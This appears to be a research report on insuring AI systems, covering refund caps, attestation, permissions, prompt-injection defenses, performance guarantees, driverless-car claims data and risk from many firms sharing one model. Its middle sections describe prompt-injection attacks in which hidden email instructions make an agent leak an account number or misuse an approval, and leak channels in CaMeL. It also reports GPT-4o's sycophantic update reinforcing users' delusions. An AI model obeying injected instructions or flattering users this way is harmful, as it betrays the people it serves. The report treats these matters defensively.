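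Suppose the retailer's payment system refuses to release more than $10,000 of refunds in any 24 hours, half the earlier figure, and its accountants spot any misuse within five days. An attacker who takes complete control of the agent's conversation can then steal at most $50,000 before the retailer switches refunds off. If the cap instead resets at midnight, an attack that runs from late Monday to late Saturday falls on six calendar days, and the maximum rises to $60,000.

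In the earlier example of a shared way past the filter, an attack caused 5,000 failures at $2,000 each, or $10 million. If all of those failures were false refunds, the cap would change the expected annual loss as follows:

| Chance of an attack each year | Expected loss without the cap | Expected loss with the cap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | $100,000 | $500 |
| 5% | $500,000 | $2,500 |
| 50% | $5 million | $25,000 |

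Nobody can estimate the chance of an attack with much confidence. An underwriter who assumes 5% when the truth is 50% will underestimate the expected loss by $4.5 million without the cap, but by only $22,500 with it. A $50,000 policy limit would protect the insurer equally well, but the retailer would have to bear the other $9.95 million, a loss the cap prevents.

The underwriter can also have an engineer read the rule that sets the cap and try to push $10,001 of refunds through a test account to see whether the payment system blocks the attempt. The result should be the same next month even if the retailer has switched to another model, because the rule doesn't depend on what the model writes.

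The five-day assumption is weaker because it depends on people. If the accountants take 15 days to notice an attack over Christmas, the maximum loss is $150,000. An insurer could make a daily check of the accounts a condition of cover.

The cap also delays legitimate refunds. If the average refund is $40, the agent can issue only 250 a day, although it handles about 27,000 conversations. In January, customers returning unwanted presents might exhaust the cap by mid-morning, and employees would have to approve the rest. The retailer will be tempted to raise the cap for the busy season and may forget to lower it afterwards.

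The cap also covers only refunds, so it would not reduce a claim if the agent defamed a supplier or told a customer to mix cleaning products that give off a poisonous gas when combined.

### Interlocks and target failure rates

Factories relied on enforced limits long before AI companies did. An interlock is a device that physically stops a machine from running in a dangerous state. If a robot arm works behind a gate, a switch can cut power to its motors when someone opens the gate, whatever commands the robot's software is sending. This protects people only if the switch works, the arm stops quickly enough, and nobody has bypassed the switch to save time.

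Ramnauth and colleagues describe a software equivalent called a shield, which checks each action before the robot takes it and changes or blocks any that are unsafe. Some designs also have a simple backup controller that takes over when the main one runs into problems. Engineers can sometimes prove that a shielded robot will never enter a forbidden state, but the proof depends on assumptions about how the robot and its surroundings behave.

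IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems. An overview from its publisher, IEC (2022), shows a typical system as a chain of input devices such as sensors, a controller, and output devices. In a boiler, these might be a pressure gauge, a small computer and a shutdown valve. The standard defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target failure rate. *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), from the 61508 Association, an industry group, gives the targets for systems that have to act once a year or less. Systems that act more often have targets per hour.

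| Level | Chance of failing when needed (occasional use) | Risk reduction | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 times | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 times | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 times | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 times | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

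To choose a level, engineers compare the risk without the safety system to the risk they are willing to accept. Suppose the pressure in a boiler gets out of control once in 10 years, and an explosion would cost $20 million. If the owner will accept one explosion in 5,000 years, the shutdown system must reduce the risk by a factor of 500, which puts it in level 2. It can fail at most 0.2% of the times it is needed. The expected annual loss then falls from $2 million to $4,000.

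Engineers can estimate whether a valve is good enough with a simple approximation:

Chance of failing when needed ≈ λ × T ÷ 2

Here λ is how often the valve develops a hidden fault and T is the time between tests. The formula divides by two because a fault will, on average, have gone unnoticed for half the time between tests. If the valve develops a hidden fault once in 250 years (λ = 0.004) and the owner tests it every year, the answer is 0.2%. Testing every two years doubles it to 0.4% and raises the expected loss to $8,000. An insurer can therefore use the owner's maintenance records to help set the price.

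### Why these targets don't fit a language model

The formula works for parts that fail at random as they age, and manufacturers can measure λ by running thousands of similar valves. Software doesn't wear out. A program with a mistake in it fails whenever the conditions that trigger the mistake occur, and an attacker will try to create those conditions. IEC 61508 therefore also has requirements for how engineers specify, write, review and test safety software. Reviewers can trace each branch of an ordinary control program, but a language model consists of billions of learned numbers that nobody can check in this way. Engineers also have to define a dangerous failure precisely, which is easy for a valve that stays open but hard for a reply that gives bad advice.

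The retailer would also struggle to show by testing that its agent meets even the easiest hourly target in the table, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. The agent handles about 1,140 conversations an hour, so it could fail dangerously in no more than one in 114 million. By the rule of three, showing this would take about 340 million test conversations without a dangerous failure, which is 34 years of the retailer's traffic. Nobody would demand this much testing for $2,000 refunds, but a similar problem would arise if the agent ran the boiler.

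Engineers can avoid the problem by setting the target for the valve instead and assuming that the model could do anything. The refund cap allows the same approach. With a 5% chance of an attack each year, the expected annual loss is $2,500 if the cap always works. If the cap fails in 1% of attacks and lets through the full $10 million, the expected loss is about $7,500. At 0.1%, it is about $3,000. A small chance that the cap fails can therefore add more to the expected loss than all the attacks in which it works. Since the cap is itself software, the underwriter has to judge that chance from the code's quality, the controls on who can change it, and test results. This is still much easier than judging how a model will respond to every possible message.

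### Proving which software is running

An insurer that has tested one version of an agent also needs to know that the customer is still using it. Remote attestation lets a chip prove to an outsider which software a computer has loaded. The chip calculates a fingerprint, a short number that changes if any part of the software changes. The insurer's computer sends the chip a random number so that the customer can't replay an old answer. The chip returns the random number and the fingerprint, signed with a secret key that the chip's security depends on. The insurer then compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version.

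This could solve a problem from the previous section, where an insured retailer could save money by making its filter less strict. If the fingerprint covers the settings file, changing the filter's threshold will change the fingerprint. The insurer could check the fingerprint every day instead of relying on what the retailer wrote in its application.

Attestation is reliable only if the manufacturer has protected its keys and the chip has no serious flaw. The fingerprint also has to cover everything that matters, and customers have to be connected to the machine the insurer checked. A dishonest retailer could run the approved agent on one computer and send its customers to another. And because the chip usually takes the fingerprint when the software loads, the fingerprint may not reveal an attacker who takes over the running program later. If the retailer reaches its model over the internet,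 as many companies do, the model's developer would have to provide the attestation.

Most importantly, attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is safe. An agent that refunds anyone who asks would pass every attestation check if it were the agent on the insurer's list. Attestation keeps a test result valid for longer, which helps little if the original test was poor.

### Permissions and approvals

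Access controls determine which data an agent can read and which tools it can use. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters ask about these controls and about the rule of two, a guideline that an agent should have no more than two of three abilities: processing untrusted input, reading private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important internal changes. The retailer's agent has all three, since it reads messages from strangers, looks up addresses and issues refunds. The retailer could comply by cutting off the agent's access to customer records, but the agent would be much less useful if it couldn't look up orders.

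The rule defends against prompt injection and resembles Leung and colleagues' advice to remove one of an agent's risky abilities before seeking insurance. They don't consider filters dependable enough, because filters reach only about 95% accuracy on known attack patterns.

In *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, Dongol (2026) uses computer-checked proofs to work out when such restrictions succeed. In one example, an agent looks up Alice's account number and then summarizes an email for her. The email contains a hidden instruction to open a web address that includes the number, which would send the number to the attacker. If the software around the agent removes the agent's web access when the agent reads the email, the model can still try to open the address, but the attempt fails.

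If an agent reads an untrusted email, then reads a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an instruction in the email can make it send the secret before the restriction takes effect. Dongol proves that an agent leaks no more than it would if it ignored all injected instructions, provided that, by the first untrusted message, the software has permanently removed every tool an injected instruction could use. The proof assumes that each injected instruction produces a single tool call, and that neither the secret nor earlier refusals affect when the model obeys.

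Human approval works only if it is specific. In another of Dongol's examples, Alice approves a reply, which gives the agent permission to send its next message. An injected instruction can then make the agent send her private data instead. If she approves the exact text, the agent can send nothing else. An underwriter who reads "a person approves all messages" on an application should ask exactly what the person approves.

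These proofs apply only to agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, which excludes the common design in which the model chooses each step as it goes. They cover leaks but not harmful actions that leak nothing, such as a false refund, so the retailer would still need its cap. Dongol's definition also ignores how much information leaks, though the amount would matter a lot to the retailer's customers. If an agent normally tells an outsider whether one guess at a secret code is correct, an attack that reveals the whole code counts as no additional leak, because the right guess could already have distinguished any two codes.

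Dongol also lists seven conditions that the surrounding software must meet, and an underwriter could turn most of them into questions. Does every tool call pass through the software that checks permissions? Does the agent carry anything from one customer's session into the next? Can outsiders write to a source that the agent trusts, such as a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers? Does displaying a reply load an image from a third party's server? An engineer can answer these by examining the system, without guessing how the model will behave.

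### Keeping instructions apart from data

Ordinary computers prevent many attacks by separating instructions from data. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of hardware that lets an operating system mark a region of memory as writable or executable, but not both. An attacker who writes code into a writable region then can't run it. Language models have no such barrier, because the owner's instructions and a stranger's email reach them as one stream of text.

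Developers often put markers around untrusted text or tell the model to ignore any instructions inside it. These habits are useful, but according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), they do not create a hard security boundary. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats it as an open question whether anyone can build a practical model that provably keeps instructions separate from untrusted text.

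CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), puts the separation outside the model. Garby, Gordon and Sands explain how it works in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026). One model sees the user's request but no untrusted text, and writes a short program to carry it out. Another model reads the untrusted text and can only return values, such as a date or an order number. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from, and blocks it from reaching a sensitive tool if the owner's policy forbids it.

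At the retailer, the program might read an order number from a customer's email, look up the delivery date, and refund the shipping if the parcel was late. A hidden instruction to refund $5,000 can't add a step to the program, but it could still cause the reading model to return the wrong order number. The guarantee therefore covers the sequence of steps better than the accuracy of their inputs.

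Garby and colleagues found gaps in how CaMeL tracks secret data. Suppose a program sets a value called "rich" to true and changes it to false if a secret bank balance is low. When the balance is high, the value doesn't change, so CaMeL still treats it as public. The program can then send an email only if "rich" is true, and the email's arrival reveals that the balance is high. CaMeL also runs inside a loop that retries failed programs, so an attacker who watches which attempts CaMeL blocks could recover a whole secret one bit at a time.

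To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues built a small programming language with computer-checked proofs about how information moves through it. They tested an agent written in the language on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. It also completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks turned off. Turning those checks on halved CaMeL's success rate. An insurer should give the proofs more weight than the score, because they also apply to attacks nobody has tried yet. But the proofs can't show that the bank chose sensible policies, or that an agent with a failure rate of 0.15% under attack is safe enough to handle large payments.

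*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* acknowledges that even perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop every attack. For example, a customer might falsely write that a parcel arrived empty. The message contains no instruction, but the agent may still issue a refund, as a human clerk might.

### Which rules can ordinary code enforce?

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, examined how many of an agent's rules ordinary code could enforce. They call these code-based checks symbolic guardrails because they follow explicit logic rather than a model's judgment. For example, before an airline's AI agent cancels a ticket, the software can check that the ticket belongs to the customer asking.

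Hong and colleagues first reviewed 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety rules, and another 24% gave it only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents set out checkable rules that applied across tasks, but five of the 25 for specialized agents did. This fits Xu and colleagues' view that insurers should cover agents with a defined role and fixed permissions.

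They then studied three benchmarks in detail. τ²-Bench tests an airline's customer-service agent, CAR-bench tests a voice assistant in a car, and MedAgentBench tests an assistant for medical records. MedAgentBench came without a safety policy, so the researchers used language models to write one, partly from an automated analysis of possible hazards.

For each rule, they judged by hand whether any of six techniques could enforce it. The techniques included checking the details of a request, forcing steps into a certain order, controlling where information can go, and asking the user to confirm through a fixed prompt. They discussed the borderline cases, and one of them wrote working checks for most of the rules they considered enforceable.

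| Benchmark | Rules in scope | Enforceable by code | Tasks with a violation, rules only in the prompt | Tasks completed, without and with checks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 (82%) | 20% | 68%, 70% |
| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 (94%) | 21% | 59%, 72% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 (60%) | 23% | 59%, 67% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | | |

The last two columns are for OpenAI's GPT-5. Simple checks were enough for 88 of the 93 enforceable rules. The checks didn't make the agent less useful, and Hong and colleagues suggest that a clear refusal helps it find an acceptable way to finish the task. The improvement on τ²-Bench was too small to distinguish from chance.

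The other 33 rules concerned tone, made-up information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. For these, Hong and colleagues suggest using another model as a judge, changing how the agent works, or rewriting the rule. Code can't enforce "do not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks", because somebody has to decide what counts as asking. It can block compensation until the customer types the word "compensation", but customers who ask for their money back without using that word would get nothing.

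The 74% figure is encouraging, but it doesn't mean that losses would fall by 74%, because it counts rules without considering how much breaking each one would cost. For example, code can't enforce the requirement that a medical assistant offer no medical judgment, and breaking it could lead to a much larger claim than breaking ten rules about booking details. The policy for the medical agent may also differ from one a hospital would write.

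The checks eliminated every violation counted, but only because the researchers counted violations of the same rules that the checks enforced. Without checks, the models on sale in late 2026 would probably break the rules less often than the models tested. GPT-5 broke a rule in 20% of the airline tasks, compared with 52% for the older GPT-4o. Even so, an airline has little reason to accept any risk that its agent will refund a flight the passenger has already taken, when a few lines of code can prevent such refunds.

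### Wrong rules and shared flaws

An enforced limit blocks only what its rule covers. If the retailer caps refunds but forgets gift cards, an attacker who controls the agent can ask for gift cards. The agent might also send out replacement laptops or discount codes, which the payment system would not record as refunds. An underwriter should therefore start by listing the ways value can leave the company, then check that a limit covers each one.

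Ramnauth and colleagues describe a general trade-off in which safeguards can cover a wide range of behavior weakly or a narrow range strongly. Engineers can define "don't touch the stove" for a robot, but they have no comparable definition of being supportive to a distressed teenager, because the same words may help one person and hurt another. Many of the losses named in AI insurance policies, including defamation, copyright infringement and bad advice, also depend on the meaning of text. Withholding an agent's access to private files can prevent a leak, but no spending limit or secure chip can detect a false statement about a roofing company.

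Relying on hardware also exposes many customers to the same flaw. In 2018 researchers used a flaw called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Someone with such a key could make a computer appear to run approved software when it didn't. Intel issued fixes, but an insurer that had given the same discount to a thousand customers with those chips would have been wrong about all of them. A bug in a popular payment system would create the same problem. Using a mixture of suppliers would reduce this risk, but the insurer would have more systems to inspect.

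Enforced limits are still a better choice than a filter for limiting refunds. Engineers can usually describe a flaw in a chip or a payment system precisely and check the fix, while a filter may have any number of weaknesses that nobody has described. The retailer needs both enforced limits for money and data and a filter for what the agent says.

### Do insurers charge less for enforced limits?

As of December 2026, no insurer appears to have published a filing, rate or discount that favors enforced limits over text-based filters. Leung and colleagues surveyed the market and concluded that current products do not seem to price an agent's configuration directly. Trout and colleagues recommend that underwriters charge less for a design like CaMeL than for a detector that a creative attacker can get around. Some insurers may already do this privately, since underwriters often negotiate specialist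 policies one customer at a time.

Insurers may find it easier to make enforced limits a condition of cover than to offer discounts for them. To offer a discount, an insurer has to estimate how much a limit reduces the expected loss, but to require the limit, it only has to check that the limit exists and that the remaining maximum loss is acceptable. Leung and colleagues recommend that insurers first use the agent's configuration to decide whether to offer cover and on what terms. Xu and colleagues would also vary the terms by type of loss. They suggest ordinary cover for database changes, which logs can verify, and lower payout limits with a larger share of the loss for the customer when the claim concerns what a model wrote.

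A good limit may even remove the need to insure against the losses it caps. A retailer that can lose no more than $50,000 to false refunds might decide to pay for them itself and buy cover only for leaked addresses and dangerous advice.

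## When can measured AI performance be insured?

A performance guarantee pays out when an AI system makes more mistakes than its seller promised, whereas enforced limits cap what its mistakes can cost. To price a guarantee, an insurer needs to know how often the system gets a particular task wrong. Munich Re's aiSure is the oldest product of this kind.

### How aiSure works

Munich Re wrote its first AI policy in 2018 for a fraud-detection model, according to the company's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Few companies wanted such cover at first, but *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that demand later grew enough for Munich Re to form a dedicated team.

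A company that sells an AI system can promise its customers a certain level of performance, and Munich Re covers what the seller owes them if the system falls short. A company can also insure AI it uses itself.

Carrier Management (2022) describes a case in which the German company TWAICE estimates the health of electric car batteries from their data, and Munich Re backs its promise that the estimates are accurate. In another, a bank that lends on property replaced its human valuers with an AI model, and Munich Re covers the bank's loss if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. The insurer Mosaic and aiSure together offer up to €15 million of cover that pays when a model misses an agreed accuracy target. Mosaic's head of AI underwriting told The Royal Gazette that Mosaic sets the target separately for each risk.

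Before quoting a price, Munich Re examines how the developer chooses data, trains the model and monitors it. It then uses past results to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. The company also checks how results vary over time and between subsets of the data, according to *Insuring AI: How Insurance Can Support AI Development*, a Munich Re underwriter's presentation to actuaries (Prosiegel, 2023). A model that caught 96% of fraud in every month of last year is a better risk than one that caught 99% in spring and 93% in autumn, even if their averages are the same.

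### A fraud detector that promises 95%

Suppose a bank handles 20 million card payments a year. Of these, 20,000 are fraudulent, and each one that goes through costs $200. A software company sells the bank a fraud detector with an insured guarantee. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the contract | What the parties agree |
| --- | --- |
| Metric | The share of fraudulent payments that the detector blocks |
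| Threshold | At least 95%, while blocking no more than 1% of genuine payments |
| Test data | The bank's payments from the previous year, with each known fraud marked |
| Trigger | A catch rate below 95% for the policy year, measured six months after it ends |
| Payment | $200 for each missed fraud beyond the allowed 5%, up to $1 million |

Without the limit on blocking genuine payments, a detector could catch 100% of fraud by blocking every payment. The six-month wait gives cardholders time to notice and report fraud that the detector missed.

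If the detector catches 93% of fraud, it misses 1,400 cases, 400 more than the contract allows, and the insurer pays $80,000. The bank bears the cost of the first 1,000 misses, much as it would with a deductible.

Suppose tests show that the detector currently catches 96%. With 20,000 frauds a year, the standard deviation of the measured rate is only 0.14 percentage points, so bad luck alone will almost never push it below 95%. The price depends on how likely the detector is to get worse, for instance because criminals change their methods. An underwriter might reason as follows:

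| Catch rate in the policy year | Underwriter's probability | Misses beyond the allowance | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 96% | 90% | 0 | $0 |
| 93% | 8% | 400 | $80,000 |
| 80% | 2% | 3,000 | $600,000 |

The expected payment is $18,400. If 30% of the premium goes to expenses and profit, the premium is about $26,300. Almost two-thirds of the expected payment comes from the 2% chance that the detector's performance collapses. Although the test measured the 96% very precisely, it provides little evidence about that 2% chance, so much of the price still depends on the underwriter's judgment.

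The threshold also determines whether the contract is really insurance. If the seller promised 97% for a detector that catches 96%, the insurer would expect to pay out $40,000 a year and would have to charge more than that. Prosiegel describes Munich Re's cover as insuring against more errors than expected. But the podcast Data Science Conversations mentions a 100% guarantee for a system that detects faults in solar panels. An insurer that backs such a promise pays for every miss, so part of the seller's premium covers a predictable cost. The seller may still find this worthwhile if the promise wins customers.

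A guarantee can also fail to match the customer's loss. If criminals switched to larger thefts, the bank might lose $5 million even though the detector missed only 600 frauds, or 3%. The insurer would pay nothing because the detector had met its target. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. Munich Re's whitepaper *Insuring Generative AI* gives the example of a detector guaranteed to catch 99% of fraud, with a payout equal to the losses incurred. That is fairer than a fixed $200 when the detector misses its target, but the customer still receives nothing for large losses that occur when the detector meets its target.

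### What the insurer needs

The bank and the software company must agree on which payments were fraudulent. Suppose the detector catches 93% of real fraud and blocks 200,000 genuine payments. If the software company counted 10,000 of those genuine payments as fraud, the measured catch rate would rise to 95.3% and the bank would receive nothing. The panel that Buckley summarizes therefore called for tamper-proof records when payouts depend on performance.

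Insurance also requires enough cases to measure performance reliably. If a small bank had only 200 frauds a year, its measured detection rate would fall below 95% in about 18% of years by chance, even if the detector's true rate stayed at 96%. The payments would be small, but the parties would spend time settling claims caused by chance rather than by a decline in the detector's quality.

The task must also be narrow. Munich Re's Michael Berger told Emerj that the company can't guarantee a model's performance if the client uses it outside the agreed specifications. A fraud detector tested on card payments may be useless for spotting false mortgage applications.

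The hardest condition to meet is that the data the AI encounters in use resemble the test data. Prosiegel distinguishes two ways this can fail: covariate shift, where the mix of cases changes, and concept drift, where the right answer for the same case changes.

An insurer can often correct for a change in the mix of cases between testing and use. In *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms*, Singh, Sarna and colleagues (2023) at Oxford and Munich Re estimate how often a model's error will exceed an agreed margin. They compare the model's predictions with known answers, giving more weight to test cases that resemble those the model will handle in use.

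Suppose a battery model makes a large error on 1% of new batteries and 10% of old ones. If 20% of the test batteries are old, the overall error rate is 2.8%. If 40% of a customer's batteries are old, reweighting the test results to match gives 4.6%, and the insurer can raise the price before the policy starts. Singh and colleagues prove that one version of their estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true failure rate, whatever the distribution of the errors.

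The proof assumes that the relationship between the readings and the right answer stays the same. If a manufacturer changes the chemistry so that the same voltage now indicates a less healthy battery, reweighting the old tests won't reveal the problem. The method also can't handle battery types missing from the test data. The insurer has to watch for these changes after the policy starts, when it has already set the price.

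### What went wrong at Zillow

The American property company Zillow has become the standard example of changing conditions. From 2018 its Zillow Offers division bought homes for cash, then renovated and resold them. It lost more than the $300 million that Buckley's panel mentioned, and its pricing algorithm may not have been the only cause.

The $300 million is close to the $304 million write-down that Zillow (2021) announced for the third quarter of that year. Zillow took the write-down because it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for. Its home-buying division lost $422 million before tax that quarter and, according to Zillow's full-year results, $881 million in all of 2021. The division had also lost $254 million in the first nine months of 2020, so bad price forecasts can't explain all of its losses.

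Zillow blamed the difficulty of forecasting. According to WRAL TechWire, it needed to predict home prices three to six months ahead and had planned for its results on homes to stay within plus or minus 2 percentage points. The pandemic, a brief freeze in the housing market and then a record rise in prices made this impossible. ZDNet's *Zillow says difficulty of forecasting, huge capital need felled home buying business* quotes the company as saying its results swung by about 12 percentage points between the second quarter of 2021 and the fourth, when it expected to lose 5% to 7%. This looks like concept drift, since a house with the same size and location would sell for a different amount a few months later.

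Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account. They alleged that managers raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7% to catch up with competitors (*Jaeger v. Zillow Group*, US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2024). Purchases more than doubled in one quarter. Zillow also cut contractors' pay, and they then turned down work, which left the company with a backlog of unrenovated homes as the market slowed. A 7% markup on a $400,000 home is $28,000, compared with $8,000 for 2 percentage points.

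Zillow's lawyers denied fraud (KSL, *US Supreme Court won't hear Zillow's bid to escape investor class action*). In October 2026 the company agreed to pay $212.5 million to settle the case, subject to court approval (Bishop, 2026, *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit*). The settlement doesn't prove that the markups caused the losses, and the experience of Zillow's competitor Opendoor suggests that the market was a large part of the cause. Opendoor wrote down $573 million in one quarter a year later, and *One Year Later* (2022) calculates that this was nearly the same per home as Zillow's write-down.

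A guarantee of the algorithm's accuracy would have paid for bad forecasts but not for managers' markups, so an insurer would have needed a record of both the algorithm's price and the final offer. Covering a large number of homes would not have protected the insurer, because the same market shift caused losses on thousands of them at once. Munich Re's policy for the mortgage bank is much safer because it covers overvaluation on the date of signing, so a fall in house prices six months later should not trigger it.

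### Driverless cars

Driverless cars have produced more usable evidence for insurers than any other AI application. A mile is a clear unit of exposure, crashes leave evidence, and insurers have long records of claims against human drivers.

The reinsurer Swiss Re and the driverless taxi company Waymo have used these records to compare Waymo's cars with human-driven private cars insured in the same postal areas. They count third-party liability claims, which other people make for injuries or damaged property, as a proxy for crashes where the car was at fault.

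The first study covered 3.8 million driverless miles in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo (2023) announced that there had been no injury claims. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers, but warns that the human rate relied on estimates of how far people had driven. The injury result was also weak evidence. By the rule of three, no claims in 3.8 million miles is compatible with a true rate as high as 0.79 per million, not far below the human rate of about 1 per million in the next study.

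That second study, by Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, in *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?*, covered 25.3 million miles and added Los Angeles and Austin. Human Progress quotes Waymo's summary of the results, which drew on more than 500,000 claims and 200 billion miles of human driving:

| Type of claim | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
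| Property damage | 9 | 78 | 88% |
| Injury | 2 | 26 | 92% |

Compared with newer cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo's cars clearly produced fewer claims, but two injury claims are too few to measure the reduction in injury claims precisely. Allowing for random variation alone, it could be anywhere from about 72% to 99%, and both claims were still open at the time. The study also compares how often claims occur, not what they cost, so an insurer couldn't simply cut its injury premium by 92%.

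Waymo took part in this research and has an obvious interest in the result. A different kind of data supports the same conclusion, although Waymo also supplied the mileage for it. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), which studies how to price liability insurance for driverless cars as their operating conditions change, cites a comparison with police-reported crashes over 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 55% fewer crashes and 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury.

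The claims studies are now old. According to the same paper, Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026, about eight times the distance in the second study. A new claims study of that distance could measure the reduction much more precisely. If injury claims had continued at the same rate, there would have been about 16, compared with about 206 for human drivers. Allowing for random variation, those counts would be consistent only with a reduction of about 87% to 96%.

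Driverless cars can perform well on average and still all share a fault. For example, a software update could make a company's driverless taxis enter closed lanes at freeway construction sites, and regulators could bar the whole fleet from freeways before anyone was hurt.

If a software fault sends Waymo's cars onto closed roads and freeway rides are suspended, an insurer that covers the company's lost income could face a claim for every affected city at once, even if there are no injury claims. When a human driver enters a closed road by mistake, regulators don't take every other driver off the freeway. An insurer can use Waymo's average crash rate to price ordinary crashes on roads like those the cars already drive, but it needs a separate estimate for faults that affect the whole fleet. Because the cars run closely related software, their 200 million miles provide much less evidence about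 these faults than about ordinary crashes.

### How far does this extend to chatbots and agents?

Munich Re already insures against false statements by generative AI, but under conditions that make the system resemble a fraud detector. Its whitepaper says each evaluation should concern a single specified task. The developer should restrict what users can ask about and in what form, and the parties should define in advance what counts as a false statement. Tests should cover a representative sample of inputs, and monitoring should continue during the policy.

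The retailer could meet these conditions for a model that reads customers' messages about returned parcels and chooses between a refund, a replacement and a referral to an employee. Staff could check 1,000 choices a month against the warehouse's records. They would struggle to do the same for an agent that discusses anything a customer brings up.

Even for a suitable task, a performance guarantee can leave severe losses uncovered. Under the terms in Munich Re's whitepaper, the insurer pays only if damage occurs and the model has performed below its threshold. Suppose the retailer's agent has to give correct product advice 99% of the time and achieves 99.5%. One of its wrong answers tells a customer to mix two cleaning products, and the resulting injury costs the retailer $2 million. The insurer would pay nothing because the agent exceeded its threshold. Performance guarantees suit losses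 that build up from many small errors, and the retailer would need liability insurance for a rare, severe loss.

Changes to the foundation model create another gap. Munich Re's whitepaper proposes pausing the cover, changing the threshold or charging more when the insurer expects or detects a significant drop in the foundation model's performance. These measures control the insurer's risk, but a pause could leave the retailer without cover just when a new version starts making mistakes. Requiring 30 days' notice before a pause would at least give the retailer time to switch back to the previous version.

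Small errors add up when an agent carries out a long task. Schneider and Szpruch warn that local mistakes can spread through a chain of actions, making the original cause very hard to trace. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes a 20-step task without a mistake only 82% of the time. An insurer should therefore measure how often the agent completes the whole task correctly, which is possible only if somebody can tell whether it did.

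Driverless cars show that a complex task can be insurable. City streets confront a car with almost as much variety as a chatbot gets from its customers, but a crash is easy to recognize and insurers can count crashes per mile. An agent that books flights could build up a similar record, because a ticket for the wrong date is easy to identify and has a known cost. A chatbot that gives advice on any subject could handle far more conversations without building such a record, because nobody would notice many of its errors.

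## What happens when one model fails for many customers at once?

Suppose an insurer covers 100 online retailers. Each faces the 5% annual chance from the earlier example that somebody shares a way past its safety filter, causing $10 million of losses. If every retailer has a different filter, attackers will get past about five of them in an average year, and the insurer will pay about $50 million and rarely more than $100 million. If all 100 use the same filter, the insurer will pay nothing in 19 years out of 20 and $1 billion in the other. The expected loss is the same, but an insurer with $200 million of capital would probably survive for decades with the separate filters and fail in the first bad year with the shared one.

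Insurers call this accumulation risk, the risk that one cause produces claims on many policies at once. Shops in different towns rarely burn down on the same day, but businesses in different countries and industries may run the same AI model. Its developer can change the model for all of them within hours, so one faulty update could cause losses at many of these businesses at the same time.

### How many businesses share a model?

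Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply most of the foundation models that businesses build on. A November study by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, *2026* (2026), reports that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on access to models, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. Open-source models receive 4% of the spending but account for 19% of the usage.

Menlo has invested in Anthropic. An earlier survey by a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending (*Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*). The ranking also depends on the measure. In Ramp's company payment records, 42.4% of businesses paid Anthropic and 39.5% paid OpenAI (*4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs*, 2026). Among 162 companies, 33% used OpenAI as the main platform for running their agents, 24% used Google and 11% used Anthropic (Marshall, *69% of enterprises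 that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, 2026).

An insurer needs to know what share of its own policyholders, weighted by their policy limits, depends on each model, and none of these figures quite measures that. Spending is a particularly poor substitute. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, so the spending shares mostly describe a small group of technology and finance companies. An insurer that covers 5,000 dentists, for example, has to find out which models dentists use.

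It is difficult to tell from the outside how a company depends on a model. *AI Catastrophe Risk*, a September 2026 study by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum from the risk modeler CyberCube, points out that a scan can show that a company uses Anthropic's Claude but not what it uses Claude for. A bank that drafts newsletters with a model would look the same as a bank that approves loans with it. Trout and colleagues add that nobody systematically tracks how many deployed agents rely on the same three providers.

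### What could hit many customers at once?

A provider can cause widespread losses without making a technical error. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because many users found it so sycophantic that it reinforced some people's delusions. Withdrawing an old model can also cause trouble, because many companies must switch to a replacement at the same time.

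Customers can share cloud providers and applications as well as a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google provide roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents run on. In October 2025 a software flaw at Amazon's cloud service caused a 15-hour outage that disrupted thousands of companies, including Lloyds Banking Group and Slack, according to Uddagiri's *Introducing Moody's RMS™ Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*. Researchers found a flaw in one shared application, Salesforce's Agentforce, that could have leaked customer records from every agent built with it.

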